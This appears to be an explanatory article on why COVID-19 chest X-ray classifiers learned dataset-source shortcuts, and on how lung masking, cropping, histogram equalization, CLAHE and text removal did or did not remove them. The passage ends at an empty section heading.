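# Lung segmentation, contrast equalization and text removal as fixes for dataset shortcuts in COVID-19 chest X-ray models

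## What problem was image preprocessing meant to solve?

Within months of the COVID-19 outbreak, researchers had proposed hundreds of machine-learning models to diagnose the disease or predict its course from medical images. Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues (2020) reported in *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* that most of these models were trained on public datasets. For many of the chest X-ray models, the images of infected patients came from one collection and the images of everybody else came from another, so a model could score well by recognising the collection. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

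Some researchers tried to fix dataset shortcuts with image preprocessing, which changes the images before training and leaves the model alone. They blacked out everything except the lungs, evened out the contrast, or cut off lettering in the corners. The aim was to remove clues about which collection an image came from, so that the model would have to rely on signs of the disease.

### What a chest X-ray can show

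A chest X-ray passes a beam through the body onto a detector. Bone and the heart absorb much of the beam and appear pale, while the air in the lungs lets it through and appears dark. Pneumonia fills some of the air spaces, making that part of the lung look hazy or white. In COVID-19, the haze most often appears in both lungs, towards the bottom and the outer edge, according to the 2021 review *COVID-19 Associated Pneumonia*.

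Radiographers normally prefer to take chest X-rays from back to front (posteroanterior, or PA), with the patient standing with their chest against the detector and the beam entering through the back. Patients too ill to stand are X-rayed from front to back (anteroposterior, or AP), often in bed with a portable machine. During COVID-19, hospitals also used portable machines so that infectious patients could stay in their isolation rooms. The view therefore gives some indication of how ill the patient was, apart from anything visible in the lungs. In two COVID-19 collections that Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues examined, the proportion of images with signs of the disease was significantly higher among front-to-back views.

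Even specialists cannot reliably diagnose COVID-19 from a chest X-ray alone. X-rays often miss mild changes early in the illness, and the haze that appears later looks much like that of other viral pneumonias. In March 2020, the American College of Radiology (ACR, 2020) warned that the findings overlap with those of influenza, SARS and MERS, and that a viral test must confirm any suspicion. Cochrane's *How accurate is chest imaging for diagnosing COVID-19?*, a 2022 review, pooled 17 X-ray studies with 8,529 participants. X-rays correctly identified 73% of the people who had COVID-19 and wrongly flagged 27% of those who did not. Accuracy also depends on the reader's experience. In *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography in high COVID-19 prevalence setting*, a study of 680 emergency patients, an expert radiologist caught 79.0% of the infected and correctly cleared 81.2% of the uninfected,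 while two residents reading together caught 75.1% and cleared 57.9%.

The published results for neural networks look oddly high next to those figures. Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, described reported accuracies as "often well over 90%". Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images*, collected 46 papers with results above 90%. A network could in principle pick up patterns that radiologists miss. The tasks also differed, since the radiologists had to sort people who all had suspected COVID-19, while many of the networks only had to separate COVID-19 patients from healthy people. But the way researchers had assembled the training data suggested a simpler explanation.

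### How source and label came to coincide

Public X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce in early 2020. Joseph Cohen and colleagues built one of the most popular collections from journal articles, websites and PDF files. By August 2020 it held about 650 images, of which 450 showed COVID-19 and only 20 showed no disease. Developers who needed more negatives turned to large archives from before the pandemic. One was the pneumonia challenge set of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), a relabelled part of an archive from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Another came from a children's hospital in Guangzhou. Some new datasets then combined existing compilations. The COVID-19 Radiography Database on Kaggle, a data-sharing site, combined Cohen's images with others from an Italian radiology society's website and 43 publications, and used the Guangzhou children as controls.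 COVIDx, which became a widely used training set, included Cohen's collection and later added the COVID-19 cases from the Kaggle database. Its makers removed duplicates by web address, but Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues still found two entries that described a 28-year-old man with a temperature of 39.1 and the same history, almost word for word. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, an overview, calls such compilations "remix" datasets and warns that mixing classes across sources can inflate performance estimates.

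COVIDx shows the consequence in plain numbers. Trivedi, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification*, kept one image per patient and counted what each of its five collections had supplied:

| Collection | Normal | Other pneumonia | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA | 8,851 | 6,012 | 0 |
| Cohen | 0 | 28 | 289 |
| ActualMed | 0 | 0 | 51 |
| SIRM (Italian radiology society) | 0 | 0 | 46 |
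| Figure 1 (case-sharing website) | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Total | 8,851 | 6,040 | 421 |

All 8,851 normal images come from RSNA, and none of the 421 COVID-19 images do. A program that could only detect whether an image came from RSNA, and labeled every other image COVID-19, would identify all 421 cases with 28 false positives among the 14,891 other patients. It would need no information about the lungs. This shortcut works for COVID-19, which the models were meant to detect, but it would not help distinguish normal chests from other pneumonia, because RSNA supplied nearly all the images of both.

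From here on, "source" means the collection or hospital an image came from. When one source supplies only positives and another only negatives, every systematic difference between the sources also separates the positives from the negatives. The model cannot learn from the training labels which of these differences are medical. Adding more images from the same two sources does not help, because each new image's source still determines its label. *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* (Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues, 2021) found significant bias in several released datasets that combined pre-pandemic and pandemic collections, and cautioned that the published results might be optimistic.

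Developers usually test a model on images held back from the training sources, which is called an internal test. This test hides the problem because source and label coincide in the held-back images too, so the shortcut still works.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks like the published ones and found that the networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, or moved a patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, the predictions changed. They concluded that only a minority of the performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19.

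### What gives a source away

The source signal is anything in an image that lets a model tell which source it came from. Some of it is easy to see. Radiographers mark the left or right side of the body with a letter, and the style of the letter varies between collections. This burned-in text is part of the image's pixels, so deleting the file's patient data does not remove it. Images from journal articles may also have arrows added by an author. DeGrave and colleagues found such annotations only in the collection that supplied their positive images.

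Medical devices are another shortcut. Patients in intensive care have cables and breathing tubes, and a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the disease. This problem predates COVID-19. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues cite an earlier audit of the NIH archive in which 80% of the images positive for collapsed lung showed a chest drain, which is the treatment. A model trained on them could learn to detect patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed.

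The images also differ in the brightness of their borders, how high the shoulders sit in the frame, and the zoom. Arias-Garzón and colleagues point to one image with a blue tint and another with a yellow tint in Cohen's collection. Sometimes the patients differ too. The Guangzhou patients were between one and five years old, while the youngest patient in Cohen's collection was 20 and the average age was 54. A model trained on those two sets could reach a high score by distinguishing young children from adults.

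Other cues are hard or impossible to see. Every X-ray system turns detector readings into shades of grey using a contrast curve that depends on the machine and its software. Sharpness depends on the detector and on how often the file has been resized. Compression, which shrinks a file by discarding fine detail, can leave faint, regular traces in the pixels. An image extracted from a PDF has probably been degraded more than one exported from a hospital archive. A radiologist ignores these differences, but a network works from the pixel values and can learn to use small, regular differences in them.

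Such signals also occur outside the hurried datasets of 2020. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a classifier trained to tell apart four large, well-established chest X-ray collections, and concludes that they contain "strong, easily learnable site-specific signatures". Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues report an experiment by Maguolo and Nanni on the COVID-19 sets, in which a network identified the source with over 90% accuracy from the border region alone, which shows no disease.

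### The hope, and how to check it

Image preprocessing was meant to make models rely on the lungs by removing cues to an image's source, such as its border. Trivedi and colleagues explain the reasoning behind two such steps. Lung masking sets every pixel outside the lungs to black, on the assumption that a model of lung disease should not need the surroundings. Histogram equalization spreads the grey levels of each image about evenly, so that the model can no longer use differences in contrast between images as a clue. Cutting off the burned-in text is meant to remove another such clue.

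The argument for preprocessing assumes that the signs of an image's source are in places where preprocessing can remove them. This assumption is weak because differences in sharpness or compression affect the lung tissue as much as the margins. Researchers have two main ways to measure whether preprocessing removes enough of the source signal.

In a source-identification test, researchers discard the medical labels, label each image with its source, and train a classifier to predict the source. If the classifier beats guessing on held-out images, the images still contain information about their source. The test comes from general computer vision, where it is called "Name That Dataset". *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (Dack and Dai, 2025) applied it to four popular chest X-ray collections and repeated it after simple transformations of the images. *Dataset-Origin Signatures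 and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) uses it on breast X-rays and explains that, because all the images went through the same preprocessing pipeline, whatever still separates the collections must have survived it.

Source and disease coincide in COVIDx, so a classifier could partly identify the source by recognising the disease, and a good score would then prove less than it seems to. Trivedi and colleagues therefore repeated the test on COVID-19 images only, where the classifier has to find some other difference. Severity could still vary between sources, so the control is good but not perfect. Whatever images are used, the test can show only that a source signal is available to a model, not whether a model trained to diagnose COVID-19 relies on it.

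Researchers use an external test to check whether a trained diagnostic model relies on signs of an image's source. They score the model on images from sources absent from training, where the training data's correlation between source and label should no longer hold. Trivedi and colleagues used a Chinese collection with 11,604 normal images, 18,236 images of other pneumonia and 1,690 of COVID-19. Because the collection contains all three labels, recognizing that an image came from it is not enough to determine the diagnosis. A model that relied on the sources of COVIDx should do much worse on this collection than on its internal test.

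A drop can have other causes, though. Images that doctors chose for publication probably show clearer disease than those of everyone who tested positive at a hospital, so the new task may be harder. DeGrave and colleagues checked for this by counting an external image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, and the gap remained. They also warned that external tests can miss shortcuts that still work at the new hospital. A network can recognise the view of an X-ray or the patient's sex there about as well as at the old one. If sicker patients get front-to-back images at both hospitals, a model that has learned the view will classify some external images correctly without detecting any disease.

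Both tests need scores that large classes cannot distort. A program that labeled every image in the COVIDx table "not COVID-19" would be right 97% of the time, so plain accuracy is nearly worthless here. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class, so the same program gets 50%, and blind guessing among five sources gets 20%. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model ranks a random positive above a random negative, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. For more than two classes, Trivedi and colleagues compute it for each class against the rest and average the results. The F1 score, from 0 to 1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that it identifies). When source and label coincide, none of these scores can show whether a model is using a shortcut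 or diagnosing disease. On the COVIDx images, the imaginary program that only checks for RSNA would reach an F1 score of 0.97 for COVID-19.

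## How do lung masking, cropping, equalization and text removal work?

Lung masking and cropping start from a segmentation, a map of which pixels in an X-ray belong to the lungs. Drawing these maps by hand is slow, so researchers draw them for a limited number of images and train a neural network to produce the rest.

### Finding the lungs

The usual segmentation network follows a design that *U-Net* (2015) introduced for biomedical images. The first half of a U-Net shrinks the image in stages. Each stage runs three-by-three-pixel filters over the image to detect patterns such as edges, then keeps only each filter's strongest response in every two-by-two block, which halves the height and width. After several stages, the network has a coarse map that describes what each region contains but has lost the exact position of the boundaries. The second half enlarges the map again, and at each size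 it attaches a copy of the finer map from the matching stage of the first half. Those copies restore the lost positions, so the output can follow the edge of a lung closely. The last layer converts the 64 values at each pixel into a score for each class, here "lung" and "not lung". A cut-off turns the scores into a binary mask, with 1 for lung and 0 for everything else.

Most of the hand-drawn lung outlines come from three small collections that predate the pandemic. A tuberculosis control program in Montgomery County, Maryland, supplied 138 X-rays, all with lung masks. A hospital in Shenzhen supplied 662, about half from tuberculosis patients. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes a merged set that includes masks for 566 of the 662. The Japanese Society of Radiological Technology (JSRT) collection has 247 images, according to *Lung Segmentation with Lightweight Convolutional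 Attention Residual U-Net*, and an international group later added outlines of the lungs and heart.

None of these images shows COVID-19. Pneumonia can make part of a lung as pale as the tissue around it, so a network trained mostly on clear lungs may leave that part out of the mask. To correct such errors, Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, trained a U-Net on existing masks, ran it on their whole collection, checked every result, and drew new masks by hand where it had failed. They repeated this process until they were satisfied. Better training material appeared later in *POLCOVID*, a Polish collection from 2020 and 2021 that includes 4,003 hand-drawn masks for its own X-rays.

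The outlines also depend on what is counted as lung. Part of each lung lies behind the heart, where an X-ray shows it only faintly. *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays* points out that the Montgomery and Shenzhen masks leave this part out. A U-Net trained on those masks will also leave it out, so masking will remove any signs of pneumonia behind the heart.

Researchers score a mask by its overlap with a hand-drawn one, usually with the Dice coefficient:

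Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here |A| is the number of pixels in the network's mask, |B| the number in the hand-drawn mask, and |A ∩ B| the number in both. Identical masks score 1 and masks with no overlap score 0. If each mask contains 100 pixels and they share 90, the Dice coefficient is 0.9.

Teixeira and colleagues reported a Dice coefficient of 0.982. Horry, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Development of Debiasing Technique for Lung Nodule Chest X-ray Datasets*, reached 0.988 with a deeper variant of the U-Net. Both values are close to the maximum of 1, but the Dice coefficient does not account for where the errors are. A mask that misses one patch covering 3.5% of the lung and is otherwise correct also scores 0.982. An error of that size hardly matters if it is spread thinly around the outline, but a missed patch at the bottom of the lung, near the outer edge, could contain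 the only visible sign of COVID-19.

### Cleaning and resizing the mask

A raw mask often has specks outside the lungs and holes inside them. Opening shaves a few pixels off every edge of the mask and then grows the mask back, which removes any speck small enough to be shaved away completely. Closing grows the mask first and then shaves it, which fills small holes. Teixeira and colleagues used opening to remove specks. Horry and colleagues used closing, plus a step that filled larger gaps, after finding pinholes in the masks of six of their 280 test images. They judged four masks to be failures and dropped those images from the test. Dropping four images is reasonable, but if very ill patients have the lungs that are hardest to segment, dropping every failure makes the test easier.

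Dilation expands the mask in case the network has drawn the edge too tightly. Teixeira and colleagues dilated by 5 pixels on images 400 pixels wide, just over 1% of the width. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, used a margin of 60 pixels on masks 1,024 pixels wide, nearly 6%, to keep useful detail near the edges of the lungs and heart. A wide margin keeps disease at the edge of the lung visible but also lets in more ribs and soft tissue, along with any wires or lettering there.

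U-Nets usually work on reduced copies of X-rays because the full-size images need too much computation. The Montgomery images measure 4,020 by 4,892 pixels, while Teixeira and colleagues shrank all images to 400 by 400. At that size, a one-pixel error in the mask corresponds to 10 to 12 pixels in a Montgomery original.

### Masking compared with cropping

To mask an image, a program multiplies each pixel by the matching value in the mask, so everything outside the lungs becomes 0, or black. Cropping uses only the positions of the mask's top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost pixels. The program cuts the image to that rectangle and leaves everything inside it unchanged, including the heart, spine and ribs. A program can also detect the lung region directly, without first making a mask. *Cross Dataset Analysis of Domain Shift in CXR Lung Region Detection* used rectangles from hand-drawn masks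 as the correct answers for this task.

Errors in the lung mask affect masking and cropping differently. A hole in the middle of a lung deletes tissue from a masked image but doesn't change the crop rectangle. A stray speck in a corner adds only a few pixels to a masked image, but it stretches the crop rectangle to that corner, where the lettering usually is. Cropping also keeps the lung behind the heart.

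Masking also adds a sharp edge where the lungs meet the black background, and a model can use the shape of that edge. Sutariya and Petersen chose cropping as their alternative partly to avoid such artificial edges. In *Unveiling COVID-19 from CHEST X-Ray with Deep Learning*, Tartaglione, Barbano and colleagues (2020) instead blurred the masks with a 3-pixel radius, which softens the edge but leaves the shape of the lungs visible.

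Sutariya and Petersen compared masking and cropping directly, but for predicting patients' race rather than the source of the images. They trained disease classifiers on one hospital collection, then measured how well the classifiers' internal features could predict race. On a second collection, the AUC for race was 0.623 without preprocessing, 0.566 with masking and 0.593 with cropping. Masking also lowered the AUC for disease on that collection from 0.742 to 0.696, while cropping left it almost unchanged at 0.738. On images from the original collection, though, the AUC for race was similar without preprocessing (0.639), with masking (0.630) and with cropping (0.641). The features therefore still contained information about race, which may only have carried over less well to the new hospital. The result is better evidence that masking can reduce diagnostic accuracy than that either method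 removes a diffuse signal.

Some researchers combine masking and cropping. Teixeira and colleagues cropped their images to the region that the mask marked and resized the result to 300 by 300 pixels. Horry and colleagues cropped their masked images until the first non-black pixel touched each side. The lungs then fill the frame in every image, which removes most differences in zoom and position. But resizing the cropped images can blur some more than others. Lungs that span 300 pixels of a 400-pixel image keep their size in a 300-pixel frame, while lungs that span only 200 pixels are enlarged by half, which makes them blurrier. If one source usually leaves more space around the chest, its resized images will be blurrier than those from other sources.

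### How histogram equalization works

Masking and cropping do not change the grey levels within the lungs, so they leave the differences in contrast that histogram equalization is meant to remove. Horry and colleagues explain that these differences come from each machine's contrast curve, the energy of the beam and the methods used to reduce scattered radiation.

A histogram counts how many pixels an image has at each grey level. From it, a program can work out the cumulative distribution function, or CDF: for any grey level r, CDF(r) is the share of pixels that are at r or darker. If the image has L possible grey levels, numbered from 0 (black) to L − 1 (white), equalization gives every pixel at level r the new level s:

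s = round((L − 1) × CDF(r))

An example image has nine pixels and eight possible grey levels, 0 to 7. Its rows are 1 1 2, 2 2 4 and 4 6 6.

| Old level r | Pixels | CDF(r) | 7 × CDF(r) | New level s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2/9 | 1.56 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5/9 | 3.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 7/9 | 5.44 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 9/9 | 7.00 | 7 |

The rows become 2 2 4, 4 4 5 and 5 7 7. The spread is only roughly even because equalization cannot assign different levels to pixels that started with the same one.

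Suppose a second machine takes the same picture with stronger contrast, so that level 1 comes out as 0, level 2 as 1, level 4 as 3 and level 6 as 7. The rows of the new image are 0 0 1, 1 1 3 and 3 7 7. The two images look different, but the darkest level still has two pixels, the next has three, and the last two have two each. The CDF values are therefore still 2/9, 5/9, 7/9 and 9/9, so the new levels are again 2, 4, 5 and 7, and the equalized images are identical.

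Equalization removes the effect of any tone curve that applies to the whole image and keeps the grey levels separate and in order. CDF(r) depends only on how many pixels are at least as dark as those at r, and such a curve doesn't change that number. Two sources that differ only in such a curve therefore become impossible to tell apart after equalization.

Real curves often break the condition because strong contrast turns several dark tones into the same black or several pale tones into the same white. If the second machine had recorded levels 4 and 6 both as 7, all four of those pixels would end up at 7 after equalization, and nothing could separate them again.

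Equalization preserves many differences between sources that are not tone curves. Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, noise shifts pixels at random, local sharpening exaggerates edges, and compression leaves texture behind. Each of these can give different grey levels to two pixels that started out the same, which changes the brightness order of the pixels, and equalization keeps that changed order. Equalization can even make faint noise easier to see, because it spreads crowded grey levels apart.

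### The tile-by-tile version, CLAHE

Ordinary equalization uses one curve for the whole image, so a region much darker or paler than the rest may gain little contrast. Contrast limited adaptive histogram equalization (CLAHE) uses a separate curve for each part of the image. The OpenCV's *Histograms* tutorial, from the makers of a free image-processing library, sets out the procedure:

1. Divide the image into rectangular tiles and compute a histogram for each one.
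2. Cap each histogram at a set height and share the excess pixels evenly among the grey levels. Without the cap, a nearly uniform tile would have its noise stretched over the whole range.
3. Equalize each tile using its capped histogram.
4. Blend the results between neighbouring tiles so that no borders show.

The settings vary widely. OpenCV's default cap is 40, while Sutariya and Petersen used 2, which limits the contrast much more. The default 8 by 8 grid refers to the number of tiles, not their size in pixels, according to the reference page in OpenCV's *Histograms*, so each tile in a 224 by 224 pixel image measures 28 by 28 pixels.

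Unlike ordinary equalization, CLAHE does not cancel a tone curve exactly, because it caps the histogram. It spreads the excess pixels across every grey level, including the empty ones, and a tone curve changes how many empty levels lie below a given pixel. If the nine pixels above are treated as one tile and the cap is one pixel per level, the original levels 1, 2, 4 and 6 become 2, 3, 5 and 7. The second machine's levels 0, 1, 3 and 7 become 1, 3, 4 and 7, so the two pictures no longer match as they did after ordinary equalization.

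CLAHE reduces large differences in brightness between regions and can make fine detail easier to see. In Sutariya and Petersen's comparison, it had no notable effect on the race signal or diagnostic accuracy.

### Why the order of the steps matters

Equalization uses every pixel in the frame, so whatever surrounds the lungs affects their new grey levels. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, and 40 of them are at least as dark as a certain patch of lung. With 256 grey levels, the patch moves to 0.40 × 255 = 102. If another hospital's image of the same chest has a black border that adds 25 pixels, the share of pixels at least as dark as the patch becomes 65 out of 125, or 0.52, and the patch moves to 133. Masking the image afterwards removes the border but leaves the patch at 133, so the border still affects the brightness of the lungs.

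Tartaglione et al. and Horry et al. both equalized the images before masking them. This order is practical because a U-Net can find the lungs more easily when its input images have similar contrast. A developer can get the advantages of both orders by equalizing a copy of the image, using the copy to find the mask, applying the mask to the original, and then equalizing the lungs.

With the steps in that order, the result depends on how the software treats the background. If black background fills 60% of a masked image, the formula above moves black pixels to 0.60 × 255 = 153, a medium grey, and squeezes the lungs into the range from 153 to 255 (white). If the background fills 80%, black pixels move to 204. The lungs' grey levels would then depend on how much of the frame they fill. The code in Debian's *hist_equal.c*, part of the VIPS image library, adds up the histogram and rescales it without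 a special rule for the background.

OpenCV's function avoids this. Its source code, available on codebrowser.dev, subtracts the count of the lowest occupied grey level before rescaling, so that level always maps to 0. In a masked image the lowest level is the black background, so it stays black and the lungs spread over the full range according to their own pixels. On the nine-pixel example, the OpenCV code gives 0, 3, 5 and 7 instead of 2, 4, 5 and 7. The formula on OpenCV's reference page counts only the pixels darker than each level, which would give 0, 2, 4 and 5. All three versions cancel the tone change in the example, but their outputs differ, so equalizing the positive images with one library and the negatives with a different one would itself create a source signal.

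Even when the background has no effect on the lungs' grey levels, the number of black pixels still shows how much of the frame the lungs fill. That share depends on the patient's build and how deeply they breathed in, but also on how each hospital frames its images. Cropping to the lungs reduces differences in this share but does not remove them, because lungs of different shapes fill different amounts of the cropped rectangle.

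Equalizing only the lungs can also obscure signs of disease, because it gives every pair of lungs roughly the same spread of grey levels. Lungs that are hazy throughout are paler overall than clear lungs, and equalization removes much of that difference. Patchy haze still looks brighter than the clear tissue around it. Including the heart and bones in the histogram provides some reference for how pale the lungs are.

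### Removing burned-in text

Masking removes all burned-in text outside the lungs but leaves any marker or arrow that overlaps the lungs. Researchers who want to keep the rest of the chest visible can remove the text separately.

The simplest way to remove text markers is to cut a fixed strip from each side of the image. This needs no detector and also removes differences in the borders. But markers are not always at the edge, and a strip wide enough to remove them all may cut off the tops or lower corners of the lungs in a tightly framed image.

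Another option is to paint black patches over the places where text usually appears, such as the upper corners. The patches should have the same size and position on every image, including images without text. If only images with text get a patch, a model can use the patch as a shortcut just as it used the text. Patches also add black pixels, so if the image is equalized afterwards, they can shift the grey levels as a black border does.

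A more selective method uses a text detector to draw boxes around the letters, then fills the boxes in using the surrounding pixels or a neural network trained on X-rays. This is called inpainting. It preserves the most anatomy, but it depends on the text detector, which may find an "L" and miss an arrow. The filled area can also be smoother than real tissue because it lacks the fine noise of the X-ray detector. A network could learn to recognise these smooth patches, which would appear only where a source had put its labels. Sutariya and Petersen suggest also inpainting the blacked-out area of masked images to reduce the artificial edges, but leave this to future research.

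In principle, then, the methods have these effects:

| Method | Can remove | Cannot remove |
|---|---|---|
| Lung masking | Text, devices and borders outside the lungs | Sharpness, noise and contrast inside the lungs; tubes and text that overlap them; lung shape |
| Lung cropping | Outer borders and corner text; with resizing, most differences in zoom and position | Anything inside the rectangle, including devices, bones and overlapping text |
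| Histogram equalization | Any tone curve that applies to the whole image and keeps grey levels separate and in order | Blur, noise, texture, local sharpening; the effects of merged grey levels |
| CLAHE | Large differences in brightness and contrast, including between regions | Blur, noise and texture; some traces of the tone curve |
| Text removal | The letters, dates and arrows that it covers or detects | Every signal outside the text; traces of the removal itself |

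## Did cutting off the burned-in text remove the signal?

Burned-in text is the easiest source signal to see and one of the easiest to delete. There is good evidence that models used it and that they still had plenty of other cues once it was gone.

### Text as a cue

The problem was known before the pandemic. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to identify which US hospital system had produced a chest X-ray. It was right for 99.95% of the images from the NIH and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital. Knowing the hospital could help a model predict pneumonia, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH images did. Ranking the combined test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

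The side markers at these hospitals were metal tokens, which often differed from one hospital to another. The tokens had an especially strong influence on the network, but it could identify the hospital without them. Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 squares and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. That number probably overstates how widely the signal was spread, since each square in the network's last layer also draws on the pixels around it. Even so, removing the tokens would have left most of the evidence of an image's source in place.

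Researchers can also miss text in the images. A second network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays with no errors in 6,254 images. Zech and colleagues discovered only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency images had distinctive text and inverted colours.

In COVIDx, the markings on the images differed by diagnosis. *Data Augmentation Using Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs) for GAN-Based Detection of Pneumonia* (Motamed, Rogalla and Khalvati, 2021) shows examples of COVID-19 images with annotations at the top left and pneumonia images with an "R" on the left side. It reports that the rest of each class followed the same pattern but gives no counts. To keep the markings away from their model, Motamed et al. segmented the lungs with a U-Net, which reached a Dice coefficient of only 0.835 on 100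 test images. They didn't train a second model on unsegmented images, so their results can't show how much the markings mattered.

The marker swap by DeGrave and colleagues is more direct evidence because it measured how a trained model responded to the text. In one pair of images, the swap lowered the model's log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive image and raised them by 13.85 for the negative image. In ordinary odds, that is a fall by a factor of about 280 and a rise by a factor of about a million, although the lungs in both images were unchanged.

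As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by their p-values, no random swap lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. These figures come from a single pair of images, so their exact size means little, but other evidence is consistent with them. When DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate network to make negative images look positive and vice versa, it often added or removed markers and annotations. Teixeira and colleagues also found heat maps that highlighted annotations.

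### Cropping to the lungs

*COVID-Net* cut off the top 8% of every COVIDx image before training to reduce the embedded text. This left the other three borders, and any marker lower down, unchanged.

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, went much further. The group had reported an AUC of 0.95 in 2020 using popular web collections, and later decided that those data had serious problems. For the new study they avoided images extracted from PDFs, left out the pneumonia images of small children, and kept only frontal views. They ended up with 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 1,069 of patients with other pneumonia from before the pandemic:

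| Source | COVID-19 | Other pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| BIMCV-COVID-19+ (Valencia region, Spain) | 335 | 0 |
| V2-COV19-NII (Hannover, Germany) | 243 | 0 |
| COVID-19-AR (Arkansas, US) | 77 | 0 |
| CheXpert (US) | 0 | 414 |
| PadChest (Valencia region, Spain) | 0 | 352 |
| NIH (US) | 0 | 303 |

Using pneumonia patients as negatives made the task harder and more realistic than separating COVID-19 from healthy chests, but the basic problem remained because each source still supplied only one label.

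Ben Ahmed and colleagues cropped the images to the lungs with a U-Net to remove the dates, letters and arrows in the corners. They rejected an image if the mask was blank or the crop was less than half the size of the original. This rule catches bad masks but could also reject a correct crop from an image with very wide margins. It also means every crop they kept contained at least half of the original image. An earlier version of the study, *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021), describes the corner text as "(mostly)" removed, which seems fair.

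They then adapted a ResNet-50, an image-recognition network already trained on everyday photographs, to the X-rays. Trained on a mix of all the sources, it reached an AUC of 0.997 on held-out images. It correctly identified 96.2% of the COVID-19 cases and 98.7% of the others. The researchers called this performance "suspiciously high", given that expert radiologists struggle with the same task.

So they trained new models on one source per class and tested them on the sources they had left out. The image counts below come from the preprint.

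| Training sources | Training images | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannover (COVID-19) and NIH (pneumonia) | 516 | 1.00, on 30 images | 0.38, on 947 images |
| BIMCV-COVID-19+ and PadChest, both from the Valencia region | 565 | 0.96, on 97 images | 0.63, on 849 images |

The perfect internal score was measured on only 10 COVID-19 images and 20 pneumonia images, so it should not be taken as exact. The study also reports very small p-values for the gaps between internal and external performance, but they come from McNemar's test, which compares two sets of predictions on the same images. The internal and external images are different, so these p-values don't support the comparison, though the first gap is so large that it hardly needs a significance test.

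### What an AUC of 0.38 suggests

A model that had learned nothing that carried over to the new sources should have had an external AUC of about 0.5. A model that scores 0.38 on this many images must be responding to something that also appears in the new images but goes with the opposite label there.

In the preprint, the model trained on Hannover and NIH images correctly labelled only 12% of the CheXpert pneumonia images and called the other 88% COVID-19. It gave the COVID-19 label to 68% of the real COVID-19 images from Arkansas and 51% of those from Spain. The CheXpert images apparently resembled the Hannover images more than the Spanish ones did, in whatever features the model used to tell Hannover from NIH.

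Ben Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the low AUC "strongly suggests" reliance on confounding information, and that seems right. But the direction of the error was probably partly luck. There were only four outside collections, and if CheXpert had resembled the NIH images instead, the same useless shortcut could have produced an AUC well above 0.5.

### Why the Spanish pair did better

Ben Ahmed and colleagues chose the two Spanish collections because both came from the same regional health system and the same team had prepared them with the same processing. They hoped that with fewer differences in machines, procedures and file handling, the model would have to learn from the disease. The results moved in the direction they wanted. The internal AUC fell slightly, as it should when a shortcut gets weaker, and the external AUC rose to 0.63.

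That is still a poor score, and it isn't directly comparable with 0.38 because the two models were tested on partly different external images. The researchers thought the second model might have learned some real signs of disease, but they attributed most of its performance to confounders. The Spanish-trained model labelled 88% of the Arkansas images correctly, against 68% for the Hannover-trained model, but a shared shortcut could explain that as easily as better diagnosis. The Arkansas images also came only from COVID-19 patients, so a model could score higher on them just by predicting COVID-19 more often.

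DeGrave and colleagues found a large gap with the same pair of Spanish datasets, and pointed out that the two were less alike than they looked. PadChest came from one hospital and BIMCV-COVID-19+ from several, and they covered different periods. Ben Ahmed and colleagues suggested two more differences that cropping would not remove. Very ill patients are X-rayed lying down, and a hospital might use one machine only on its COVID-19 ward, so a model could infer the diagnosis from any trace of that machine. They may have increased the difference in illness severity themselves by choosing the X-ray from each COVID-19 patient's most severe stage.

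They also tried to repair the Hannover and NIH model by training it further on 80 COVID-19 images from Spain and 80 pneumonia images from CheXpert. Accuracy rose from 51% to 98% on the Spanish images and from 12% to 94% on CheXpert. But each new source again had only one label, so the model may just have learned what two more collections look like.

The researchers checked with Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that most affect a network's prediction, but the maps were inconclusive. Even clear maps might not have settled the question, since an image's source can leave traces in the part that shows the lungs.

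### What is missing from the cropping experiment

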